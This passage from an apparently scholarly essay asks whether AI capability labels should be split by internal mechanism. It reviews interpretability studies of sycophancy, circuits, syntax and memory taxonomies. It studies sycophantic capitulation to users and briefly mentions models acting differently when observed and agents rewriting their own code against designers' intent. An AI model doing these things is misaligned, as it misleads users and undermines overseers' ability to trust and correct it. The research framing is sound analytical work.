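Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a family of distinct behaviours. Their conclusion is convincing for the split between praise and agreement, but sycophantic and genuine agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true. A model might represent "agreeing" and "this claim is false" as separate components. Sycophantic agreement would then combine the two and point in a different direction from genuine agreement, even though the model used the same component to agree in both cases. The near-perfect match between the two kinds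 of agreement in the early layers fits this idea. Cabeza and Moscovitch prefer this kind of explanation for memory.

The researchers do not mention neuropsychology or memory. They conclude generally that "shared behavioral labels do not guarantee shared mechanisms", which is close to the reasoning Craver found in neuroscience. However, they do not ask when different mechanisms should count as different kinds.

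### Facts and opinions

Of these researchers, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) borrow most directly from neuropsychology. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, they take double dissociation as their model and cite Tim Shallice, who had helped describe the patient K.F.

They divided sycophantic agreement into two kinds. In *factual sycophancy*, the model corrects a false claim and then gives in when the user objects. In *opinion sycophancy*, it declines to endorse a strong opinion and then adopts it when the user objects. (Vennemeyer and colleagues note that people often call agreement with a false factual claim "opinion sycophancy", so the names are not yet settled.) The researchers produced 3,000 conversations of each kind, with objections drawn from the same ten phrases, such as "No, that's not right", and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B and to Gemma-3-12B,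 an open model from Google. They made a steering vector for each kind and tested it on both kinds. The table gives the largest change, in percentage points, that each vector produced in the rate of sycophancy.

| Behaviour | Gemma, own vector | Gemma, other vector | Llama, own vector | Llama, other vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | 68 | 64 | 22 | 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy | 80 | 82 | 59 | 19 |

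In Gemma the two vectors were nearly interchangeable, with a cosine of +0.84. In Llama each behaviour responded better to its own vector, and the cosine was −0.11. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to recognise one kind of sycophancy from the model's internal activity, and tested them on both kinds. They scored the probes by how often a sycophantic response ranked above a non-sycophantic one, where guessing gives 0.50. A probe trained on facts scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Gemma, but 0.91 on facts and 0.61 on opinions in Llama.

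The dissociation in Llama is less complete than the cosine suggests. The opinion vector was selective, changing opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11. The factual vector was hardly selective, changing factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19, so the experiment shows only half of a double dissociation. Factual sycophancy may simply be harder to steer in Llama, which would make any selectivity in the factual vector hard to detect. A cosine from a single layer is also limited evidence, since the cosine between the two kinds of agreement in Qwen3-30B changed greatly from layer to layer.

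The probe results for Gemma are also in some doubt. A classifier given only the text of Gemma's replies did almost as well as the probes, which used its internal activity. Gemma may use similar phrases when it gives in on facts and on opinions, and a probe that had learned those phrases would transfer easily between the two. Similar phrasing does not explain why the steering vectors transferred so well, and their transfer is the better evidence that the two behaviours share something in Gemma.

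Baez and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama. The lowest rates they could reach without spoiling the replies were 11 per cent for facts and 14 per cent for opinions with one combined vector, and 9 and 7 per cent with two separate vectors. The improvement for opinions is useful, but two vectors have two strengths to adjust instead of one, which usually helps. The two-signal models of memory had the same advantage.

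### Different models, different divisions

Memory researchers could assume that healthy people's brains are organised in broadly the same way, so a division found in a few patients would probably hold for everyone. The results for Gemma and Llama suggest that this assumption is unsafe for language models. Bair and colleagues found a similar difference between model sizes. In two small Llama models, removing a single head reduced scores to near chance on tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and on a general knowledge test in the same multiple-choice format. They found no such head in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher who studied only the small models might have concluded that these kinds of knowledge form one capability, although the scores may have fallen together because the tests shared a format.

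Kim and colleagues report more agreement between models. They found an average similarity of 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the ability profiles of three models. This is not evidence of a common organisation, because by the formula they give, two lists of ten random scores would on average be more similar.

Craver's principle applies to one system at a time. If Llama gives in to users about facts and opinions by different mechanisms, that is a reason to divide the sycophancy label for Llama. If Gemma uses one mechanism for both, the difference between the two models is a case of multiple realisation, as with the two kinds of clock, and is not by itself a reason to divide the label for every model. Someone who reduced factual sycophancy in Gemma by steering could then expect opinion sycophancy to fall by about as much, but in Llama they would have to check whether opinion sycophancy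 had also fallen.

Craver's other conditions for splitting a kind were differences in triggers, role and history. Factual and opinion sycophancy have different triggers by definition, and the models respond to them differently. Gemma gave in about facts in 74 per cent of the conversations that the researchers could classify, and about opinions in 26 per cent. For Llama the figures were 34 and 44 per cent. Yet one vector changes Gemma's behaviour in both situations, so separate triggers do not by themselves show separate mechanisms. Praise and agreement differ more clearly, since a model can praise someone who has made no claim.

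Recitation and logic are the best candidates for capabilities with different histories. A model learns a recitation from one text but needs rules of inference for many, and curvature roughly measures that difference. Sherry and Schacter gave a similar reason for expecting habits and memories of events to be separate. The parallel does not settle where arithmetic belongs, because sums follow general rules but a model may have learned many of them one at a time. None of these experiments followed arithmetic and logic through training to see whether they develop separately. Researchers could do that by saving copies of a model during training and making the same edit to each.

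## Objections to dividing AI capabilities by mechanism

A researcher who divides a label such as "reasoning" because a model uses two mechanisms for it has to be able to count mechanisms. Research on *circuits*, the sets of components that together carry out a task, shows that counting them is difficult. Critics also point out that studying a model's internals can give researchers reason to join labels as well as divide them, and that a label may not need to match a mechanism.

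### Counting circuits

To find a circuit, researchers treat a model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward blocks joined by *edges*, each of which carries one component's output to another. They estimate how much each edge contributes to the right answer on each example, average the estimates over all the examples, and keep the edges that score highest. They then disrupt every other edge and measure how much of the model's performance survives. This is the circuit's *faithfulness*:

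faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one, G is the whole model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with everything disrupted. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1, and one that does no better than the disrupted model scores 0.

Averaging over examples assumes the model handles them all in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B.

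| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for addition was useless for boxes, and the circuit for boxes was nearly useless for addition, but a mixture of the two tasks produced one circuit that worked for both. About 98 per cent of its edges came from the two separate circuits, so it was a combination of them rather than a new mechanism. Finding one faithful circuit for a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark measures one thing.

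The researchers then asked whether ordinary tasks are also mixtures. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but keeping the same kind of problem. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others, making 136 pairwise comparisons across three models. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in 43 comparisons, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

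The result is less dramatic when counted by test rather than by pair. Each pair involves two tests, and the circuits passed 172 of the 272 tests, or 63 per cent. Many of the one-way results may also occur only because a harder variant needs everything an easier one needs and something more. In one of the team's examples, a circuit for adding three numbers could also add two, but a circuit for adding two could not add three, and few people would call these separate capabilities.

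Three-quarters of the pairs came from the box task, where some variants differed only in the position of the object being asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions got further apart, so there was no obvious place to separate one mechanism from another, and one could count one, two or eight.

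### Different circuits for the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common a task's words were in the training text, which should not affect how the task is done. Their models read five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and had to produce the sixth. The team drew the words from four frequency bands, one per condition, and mixed the bands in a fifth condition. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five models, which had between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, for a total of 75 circuits.

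Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5 per cent of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6 per cent. This difference might suggest that the models process rare and common words differently, but the method did not find the same circuit twice even within one band.

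The team therefore tested the extra edges by starting with the edges found in all five conditions and adding those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the added edges came from and by 73 points on the others, so the edges were useful but hardly specialised. The team also copied internal activity from a run on one word list into a run on another. In the four larger models, the answer then matched the first list at least 94 per cent of the time, whether or not the two lists came from the same band.

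Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits perform the same computation. A model may have several routes that do the same job, and a method that removes edges one at a time can keep any of them, depending on small differences between examples.

The team's tests would give this conclusion little support if they always found a single mechanism, so the team also trained ten very small models on a task with two rules. A symbol at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, while disabling feed-forward blocks impaired recall but not copying.

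This double dissociation gave the researchers independent evidence of two mechanisms, and their circuit analysis found the same division. Circuits for one rule transferred almost perfectly to new examples of that rule, but the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Because the researchers designed the task to need two routes and kept only the models where the routes were plainly separate, the check shows that the tests can detect a clear division, but not that they would detect a subtler one in an ordinary language model.

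### Why the choice of grain matters

The number of mechanisms behind copying depends on how we decide that two circuits are the same. We could count up to fifteen in each model if circuits must have the same edges to be the same, but we would count one if their internal activity must be interchangeable.

Requiring circuits to work equally well on each other's inputs might give a third answer. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 per cent on more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72 per cent on rarer words. Rai and colleagues might well have counted this as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the circuits for rare words being larger. They also did not examine individual word positions or features inside a component, where there could be further divisions.

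The choice of level of detail determines how many kinds Craver's principle yields. This is a form of the circularity that Francken and colleagues described in neuroscience.

Even when examples are sorted automatically, researchers still have to choose how finely to divide them. Rai and colleagues proposed grouping examples by the edges that matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2, the method produced seven groups. No group contained examples from both tasks, so the method separated the tasks but also divided them further. With variants of a single task, it divided the examples too finely, and the researchers set the number of groups by hand. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms.

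A defender of splitting can reply that some levels of detail are better than others. Both teams test whether what they find in one condition works in another, and neither treats a difference in edges alone as enough evidence of different mechanisms. By that standard, their results conflict less than they seem to. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying problem unchanged, but asking about the eighth object instead of the first changes what the model has to find. The seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other variant are the best candidates for a real division. How much transfer has to fail before we should count two mechanisms instead of one still has no general answer.

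### Findings that merge labels

Some studies suggest that familiar distinctions are finer than the ones inside a model. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they used 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, to find the 1 per cent of a model's units whose activity differed most between the two. Disabling these units lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another.

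The test materials treat three kinds of agreement as separate categories: between subject and verb ("the dogs bark"), between determiner and noun ("these dogs"), and between a pronoun and the word it refers to ("the girl saw herself"). On average, the units for phenomena in one of these categories overlapped by 15 to 23 per cent with the units for the other two, but by only 6 to 8 per cent with the units for other kinds of grammar. The researchers conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models. In the category of quantifiers, words such as "every" and "most", each phenomenon had a consistent set of units, but the sets barely overlapped, which is a reason to split the category.

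The case for merging is at most suggestive. Most of the units were not shared between kinds of agreement. When the researchers swapped nouns or verbs to change a sentence's meaning but not its grammar, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent, only slightly less than the units for different kinds of agreement overlapped with each other. The researchers also describe their evidence as mainly correlational. A stronger test would be to disable the shared units and see whether all three kinds of agreement fail together.

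Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used a more direct method. They ran a model on two nearly identical sentences and replaced one component's activity in the first run with its activity in the second, to see how much that component affected the next word. They applied this to two groups of constructions:

- In a *filler-gap dependency*, a word early in the sentence fills a role later on. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked".
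- A *negative polarity item* is a word such as "any" or "ever", which usually needs a trigger such as "no", "only" or a question.

The seven filler-gap constructions depended on the same few attention heads in the middle layers. Strengthening the components involved also improved the models' judgements of whether sentences were acceptable. The eight constructions with negative polarity items showed no shared mechanism of this kind. Linguists have a general term for each group, but only the term for filler-gap constructions matched a shared mechanism in the models.

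The researchers also followed two of the filler-gap constructions through training. In one collection of English text, embedded questions like the example above are about 15 times as common as sentences such as "Who the dancer is listening to is you". The mechanism for embedded questions had nearly reached its final strength after 4,000 training steps, while the one for the rarer construction was still developing after 10,000. Both mechanisms ended up using the same components. So a difference in history, which Craver listed among the signs of separate kinds, does not always lead to separate mechanisms.

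### One mechanism for context, two for its use

A model can use one mechanism for things that people usually distinguish, and separate mechanisms for things that people usually treat as one. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other versions put the second colour in a belief, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. Theories of meaning usually treat these contexts separately because they permit different inferences. For example, Alice can believe the cup is green without believing her birthday present is green, even if the cup is her birthday present.

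The team trained a small *subspace*, a set of directions in the model's internal activity. Copying the activity in those directions from one prompt to another switched the model's answer between the real colour and the alternative. A subspace trained on one kind of context also switched the answers for other kinds 79 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 38 per cent for random subspaces. The researchers had decided in advance to call the mechanism shared if a transferred subspace performed at least 70 per cent of the way from a random subspace to one trained on the same kind of context. All three models passed, two of them narrowly, with averages of 73, 89 and 71 per cent.

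In another experiment, the model also had to apply a rule, such as giving blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. The researchers trained one subspace to change the colour the model reported and another to change the person it chose. The table shows how often each subspace changed each answer.

| Model | Subspace trained on | Reported colour changed | Chosen person changed |
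|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | reported colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | chosen person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | reported colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | chosen person | 29% | 100% |

In Qwen, the researchers could make the model report a different colour without changing the person it chose, although the choice was supposed to depend on the colour. The separation was much weaker in Falcon3, and they could not test it in Pythia-2.8b, which failed to apply the rule. Depth may account for some of the difference between Qwen and Falcon3, because the researchers worked at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, where a change might affect only the word the model is about to produce, but at layer 13 of 22 in Falcon3.

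The method may also be unreliable. Kumon and Yanaka found that subspaces trained this way gave unstable results on unfamiliar words, whereas simply replacing a component's activity gave consistent ones. Steele and colleagues used random subspaces to guard against a spurious fit, but each result in the table comes from a single run.

A supporter of dividing labels by mechanism can accept all these findings, because the approach does not require the number of labels to grow. Supporters also have some reason not to merge labels too quickly, since performances that share a mechanism can still fail separately. Steele and colleagues found that capable models distinguished what Alice used to believe from what she believes now, but often confused "Alice might believe the cup is blue" with "Alice believes it is red". A single label covering both distinctions would hide that weakness.

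### Constructs defined by their relations

Even a reliable count of mechanisms would not settle what a label should mean, because psychologists disagree about what makes a test a valid measure of a construct. Denny Borsboom defended a causal account in 2004, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Evidence about mechanisms would matter a great deal under this account. If a model's scores on school mathematics problems depend on separate machinery for planning and for arithmetic, as Merullo's edit weakly suggested, it is doubtful that a single attribute called "mathematical reasoning" causes them.

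In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account, in which a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, the set of relations it is expected to have with other constructs and with measurements. For example, people who reason well should be good at continuing number sequences and judging syllogisms, and should tend to have good working memory, but their emotional intelligence could be high or low. Researchers check whether scores are correlated or uncorrelated as expected.

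Freiesleben objects that defenders of the causal account have no good way to apply it to language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving as a reasoner would. He considers three replies.

- Defenders could appeal to mechanistic interpretability. He answers that it has mostly explained narrow things, such as how a model represents Paris or the Golden Gate Bridge, or how it adds. It would need to connect internal structures reliably with something as broad as reasoning.
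- They could say that models have no capabilities to measure. He thinks this is too restrictive, because words for capabilities help people describe and predict what models do.
- They could identify a capability with the behaviour itself. But doing well on one test does not cause a model to do well on another, so only a pattern of correlations is left, which is what a nomological network describes.

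On this view, an ablation that separates arithmetic from logic does not by itself justify dividing "reasoning". One word may still be adequate if the two scores rise and fall together across models and relate to other abilities in the same way. If they do not, either the tests are poor or the theoretical network of relations between abilities is wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. He adds that revising the network changes what the construct means. Two researchers with different networks for "reasoning" are using the word in different senses, so splitting the label partly means choosing a new meaning.

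The weak point is relying on correlations across models. Larger and better-trained models tend to improve at many things at once, so two abilities could be highly correlated even if they shared no mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between two measures of their circuits when they pooled models of different sizes, but an average correlation of only 0.01 within a single model. Those measures were not capability scores, but a set of benchmarks could fit a network for the same reason. Editing one model avoids the problem because its size and training stay the same.

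Freiesleben accepts that a good fit between scores and theory proves nothing about causes, and notes that some philosophers see the rival accounts as complementary. Researchers could therefore include the effects of ablations among the relations a network has to explain. Evidence about mechanisms would then count in his account, but would not settle the matter alone.

### Starting from behaviour

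Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to how researchers look for beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. Researchers usually list the features of, say, a belief and look for an internal representation that has them. For a belief, the representation should usually be accurate, fit with the model's other beliefs, appear across many topics and guide what the model does. Researchers often train a probe to tell true statements from false ones, and treat its success as evidence for such a representation.

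Friedman and Duede reply that *acceptance* could pass the same tests. To accept something is to act on it without necessarily believing it, as a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial. Like belief, acceptance guides behaviour, covers many subjects and has to be reasonably consistent. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while what people accept depends on what is at stake. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the model does. A probe trained on one set of labelled statements cannot make this distinction, and it may not be detecting truth either, since most true statements in such a set are also ones that experts believe.

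Their argument comes from a 2017 neuroscience paper by John Krakauer and his colleagues. Krakauer had previously questioned the idea of procedural memory with Stanley. One of the paper's examples is a fish that finds objects in the dark by producing an electric field. When two such fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had not revealed.

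Friedman and Duede want researchers to study models in the same way. They suggest varying a model's training and instructions, the kind of request it receives, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They think research on mechanisms is still worth pursuing but do not expect it to provide most of the answers.

Memory research partly supports these objections, because researchers needed a behavioural test, mirror drawing, to discover what H.M. could still learn. But healthy people both improve at the task and remember the sessions, so watching them gave little reason to suspect two kinds of memory until researchers tested someone with a brain injury. Similarly, in the fish example, scientists learned which signals to use by observing behaviour, but those observations did not reveal the filter. Both cases support studying behaviour before looking for mechanisms,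 but they don't show that mechanisms should have no influence on the categories.

Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it, which weakens behavioural tests of AI. Evidence from inside the model could be especially useful in such cases. Their argument is about beliefs and other mental states, and it applies to capability labels only by extension. A model can be good at arithmetic whether it believes its answers or merely accepts them.

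### Prediction as the test of a split

Supporters of splitting can concede that finding two mechanisms is only a reason to suspect that a label covers two things. They can still argue that a division is justified when it predicts failures or transfer that the old label did not. The division of memory did this for mirror reading.

This answer also addresses some of the earlier objections. Researchers can stop dividing when a finer division no longer improves their predictions, although a developer who wants to fix one error may need finer categories than a buyer who wants to compare models. A correct prediction also adds a new relation between measurements to the nomological network. Because the predictions are about what models do in new situations, testing them provides the behavioural evidence that Friedman and Duede demand.

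There is little evidence so far that mechanistic divisions of AI capabilities pass the test. The separation of report from inference suggests that a model might state a fact correctly but fail to use it. Steele and colleagues observed something like this when they asked models about the colours of up to eight objects, both in reality and in a painting. Smaller models could repeat colours they had been told but often failed to derive them from a rule. With eight objects, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model derived 31 per cent correctly, while the strongest models derived at least 90 per cent. But the researchers did not present this as a prediction from their internal findings, and deriving a colour is harder than repeating one. Finding a model that could use a colour in a rule but not report it would be much better evidence.

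Merging labels led to a more successful prediction in the same study. If one mechanism serves many kinds of context, a subspace trained on some kinds should also work on one that the researchers introduced only later. A subspace trained on sentences about the past switched the answers for sentences about the future 81 to 90 per cent of the time in the three models, compared with about 30 per cent for random subspaces.

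Rai and colleagues had mixed results when they tested the groups their sorting method produced. They focused on the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant. The method mostly separated the two variants in each pair, and in four pairs the new circuits clearly worked for different variants. For the remaining 129 pairs, the groups did not consistently show more structure than the same number of random groups. This comparison is useful because dividing examples into more categories can make the data look more orderly even if the categories are meaningless.

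A fair test would also include a division based only on behaviour. Someone who splits "mathematical reasoning" into planning a solution and doing the sums might predict that extra training in arithmetic will help with problems that have simple plans and large numbers, but not with problems that have complicated plans and small numbers. Someone who relied on the old label would expect both to improve. But a schoolteacher who had never looked inside a model could make the same split and the same prediction. If the teacher's division worked equally well, researchers could have drawn it without studying the mechanisms, though the mechanisms might still explain why it worked.

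Evidence about mechanisms is more useful when models behave alike but respond differently to a change, as Gemma and Llama did when researchers steered their sycophancy. Developers could test whether this difference also predicts how each model responds to training against sycophancy about facts. If sycophancy about opinions then fell in Gemma but not in Llama, developers would have a practical reason to use two labels for Llama. They would have had difficulty finding that reason by counting how often each model gave in.

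## Human memory categories in AI evaluation

AI researchers borrow both the method and the categories of memory research. The ablation and steering experiments on language models use the method, which is to intervene on a system, see which kinds of performance fail together, and revise the categories to fit. Much of the work on testing AI systems and giving them memories starts instead with episodic, semantic and procedural memory, categories that this method produced for people and other animals. It then looks for a counterpart to each in the machine, or builds one.

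Borrowing results from studies of human memory is quick, and a list of human abilities can help testers notice things they would otherwise overlook. But the evidence from the patients H.M., K.F. and Boswell is about human brains, and it doesn't show whether an AI system that forgets events will also forget facts.

### Memory in two tests of general intelligence

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to judge how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means matching people across the full range of thinking. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, lists ten faculties and recommends testing AI systems and a large sample of adults on the same tasks. One of the ten is memory, which the paper divides into five abilities. Three are the familiar semantic, episodic and procedural memory. The other two are *prospective memory*, which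 is remembering to do something when the time comes, and *forgetting*, which is removing information that is wrong, outdated or irrelevant.

Their evidence for this division comes from research on people. For procedural memory they cite Cohen and Squire's mirror-reading experiment, and a footnote adds that procedural learning can be dissociated from the learning of facts "in humans". They describe no experiment in which an AI system lost one of the five abilities and kept another.

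Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will not be relevant to AI and that AI systems will have processes people lack, so they call their taxonomy a starting point. However, they apply this warning unevenly. They decline to use short-term and long-term memory as categories because these are mechanisms "specific to humans", and say they want to measure how well a system keeps track of information by any mechanism. The same objection applies to procedural memory, a category that rests largely on studies of amnesia.

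Burnell and colleagues could reply that facts, events and skills are different things to remember, for an AI system as well as for a person. That is a good reason to test all three, especially for comparing AI with people. But they also hope the scores will help explain why systems fail. For that purpose, it matters whether an AI system's scores on the tests under one heading rise and fall together, and the human studies they cite do not address this.

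In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) divide memory differently because they start from different human evidence. Like Kim and colleagues, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists derived mainly from correlations among people's test scores. Three of their ten abilities concern memory: working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval. General knowledge is a separate ability. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score.

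An AI system earns points for storage only if it can recall material in a new session with external tools switched off. One example task is to read a short story and answer questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI has since superseded, no points for storage and compared the deficit to amnesia. But H.M. improved at mirror drawing despite his amnesia, whereas a model with fixed weights and no other store retains neither facts nor skills from one session to the next.

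The word "procedural" has also changed meaning. In one of the storage tests, for "procedural association", the system is taught a named cipher and must later encrypt a message when given only the cipher's name. H.M. would presumably have failed this test, because he would have had to recall the rules.

In people, tests of reasoning about new problems predict performance on other mental tests well. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this may not hold for AI, so they weight all ten abilities equally. The same doubt applies to the categories, because the tests were grouped by correlations among people's scores. A nomological network for AI would need correlations among AI systems' scores.

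The two frameworks could also score the same product very differently. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they accept that looking up a historical date on the internet does not demonstrate memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard database searches and very long inputs as "capability contortions" that hide the lack of real storage. An assistant that used a built-in database to recall last week's conversation might do well under the first framework but get no credit for that recall under the second.

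A third taxonomy is more explicit about what borrowed categories can do. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, sort 91 skills into 14 domains and arrange these in three layers, with memory in the lowest partly because it appears early in infancy. They say that their categories come from human cognitive science, not the architecture of language models, and that the dependencies they propose are hypotheses that constructing the taxonomy did not validate. One is that understanding a long passage builds on memory, because a reader has to remember what came earlier. An ablation could test whether this hypothesis, drawn from human cognition, holds in a model. If it does, damage that impairs memory should also impair understanding of long passages, while some other damage should impair understanding and spare memory.

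### Human categories in agent designs

Designers of *agents* have gone further and built the human categories into their systems. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly selects an action, receives the result and selects the next action. The model retains nothing between calls, so the designer has to add storage. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed an influential plan for adding it, known as CoALA.

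| Kind of memory in CoALA | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Working | current goals, recent inputs and intermediate results |
| Episodic | records of the agent's earlier experiences |
| Semantic | knowledge about the world and the agent itself, for example in a text database |
| Procedural | the language model's weights and the agent's program code |

The agent uses a long-term memory by copying it into working memory, where the model can reason about it, and learns by writing to one of the long-term stores. Sumers and colleagues warn that changing procedural memory is the riskiest kind of learning, because an agent that rewrites its own code could introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions.

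Agent designers took the categories from psychology and from Soar, an older architecture for AI programs that kept facts, past behaviour and if–then rules in separate stores. Soar's designers had drawn on psychological theories such as Atkinson and Shiffrin's. Neuroscientists had borrowed the word "procedural" from AI, and agent designers borrowed it back. Agent designers could build the distinction into their systems, but Cohen and Squire had to test it on patients.

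Two months before CoALA, *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (2023) had already described an agent with semantic, episodic and procedural stores that "mimic human's long-term memory". The agent's episodic memory kept only a fixed number of recent actions and messages, to save space. By 2026 the scheme was common enough that *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) called CoALA's version "a default reference taxonomy".

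*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, finds a "striking structural alignment" between agents' memory stores and Tulving's categories. This is weak evidence that the categories suit AI, because many of the agents' designers copied them. The survey also notes a large difference between human and agent memory. People reconstruct past events and often distort them, while most agents retrieve stored text word for word.

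Researchers disagree about which AI memory store matches which category of human memory. CoALA classifies the model's weights as procedural memory and a database of text as semantic memory. *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the weights as both semantic and procedural, and compares a stored history of conversations with a user to episodic memory. Neuroscientists who disagreed about the hippocampus could try to settle the question with a more precise lesion, but AI researchers already know where the information is stored. They disagree about which resemblance to human memory matters.

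### Rules for updating and forgetting

In *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, Roynard (2026) makes the more practical criticism that CoALA names semantic and episodic memory but does not give them different rules for updating and forgetting. In Roynard's example, an agent might store the claim that LoRA, a way to adjust a model's weights with little compute, achieves 95 per cent of the quality of full retraining. It might also store the fact that a user corrected it about LoRA yesterday. The claim should stand until better evidence replaces it, and the agent should then keep both versions and record which is newer. The memory of the correction can fade unless something similar happens again.

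The criticism is mostly fair. CoALA does describe different ways of writing to the two stores, since agents record experiences in episodic memory and conclusions in semantic memory. But Sumers and colleagues concentrate on adding memories and say that researchers have seldom studied how agents should modify or delete them. Schacter and Tulving required anyone who proposed a human memory system to state the rules it works by, and two stores with the same rules would not meet that standard.

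Separate rules for each kind of memory can also be wrong. Roynard describes a database called NornicDB in which episodic memories have a half-life of 7 days, semantic memories 69 days and procedural memories 693 days. A fact stored as a semantic memory and never refreshed would keep less than 3 per cent of its original strength after a year, even if it was still true. The half-lives equal decay rates of almost exactly 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 a day, which suggests that someone chose round numbers instead of measuring how long each kind of record stays useful.

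Roynard proposes four layers: knowledge, which newer evidence replaces; memory, which fades; wisdom, or lessons about what works, which an agent revises only after enough evidence; and intelligence, the reasoning that leaves no record of its own. Human memory differs from this scheme, since people forget facts too. Roynard justifies the layers mainly by what each kind of record needs, but also says that Cohen and Squire's work with amnesic patients "validates" a separate layer for wisdom. That work is evidence only that human brains separate skills from facts, not that a database would work better if it did the same.

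A small pilot study tests the design more directly. A language model answered 80 questions about long conversations, half on contradictory statements and half on the order of events. It scored 46.3 per cent with separate stores for knowledge and memory, against 33.4 per cent with a single store. But the experimenter used the test's own labels to send each question to the right store. When a simple keyword rule chose the store instead, in a comparison with only two conversations, the separate stores scored 12.5 points lower than the single one. The two stores also searched their records differently, so the gain may have come from better searching. A stronger experiment would swap the stores' rules, so that facts fade and experiences replace one another. If the division is right, this swap should reduce performance more than using one set of rules for everything.

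### One fact in three stores

Suppose the testers of a library's AI assistant invent the fact that the reading room closes at 6.40 on Thursdays. They can give the assistant this fact in three ways. They can train the model on it, which puts it in the weights; mention it in a conversation, which puts it in the *context*, the text the model is currently processing; or enter it in an external database that the assistant searches when someone asks a question. Because the fact is invented, they can make three copies of the assistant and be sure that each has it in only one place.

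The stores are separate by construction, so most of the dissociations between them are unsurprising.

| Intervention | Fact in weights | Fact in context | Fact in database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the weights from before the training | lost | kept | kept |
| Start a new conversation | kept | lost | kept |
| Turn off the database search | kept | kept | lost |
| Disable the attention heads that retrieve information from context | probably kept | probably lost | probably lost |

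The first three rows follow from the design, while the last is a prediction about the model. The assistant copies a database record into its context before the model reads it, so damage to the model's machinery for reading the context should affect both stores.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) supports part of this prediction. Disabling a small set of attention heads severely impaired retrieval from context, but the models still answered questions from their weights, such as which country Paris is in, about as well as before. In a different experiment, Merullo's edit had roughly the opposite effect, harming closed-book answers more than open-book ones. Together, these results suggest that the assistant can store a fact in three places but perhaps use it in only two ways.

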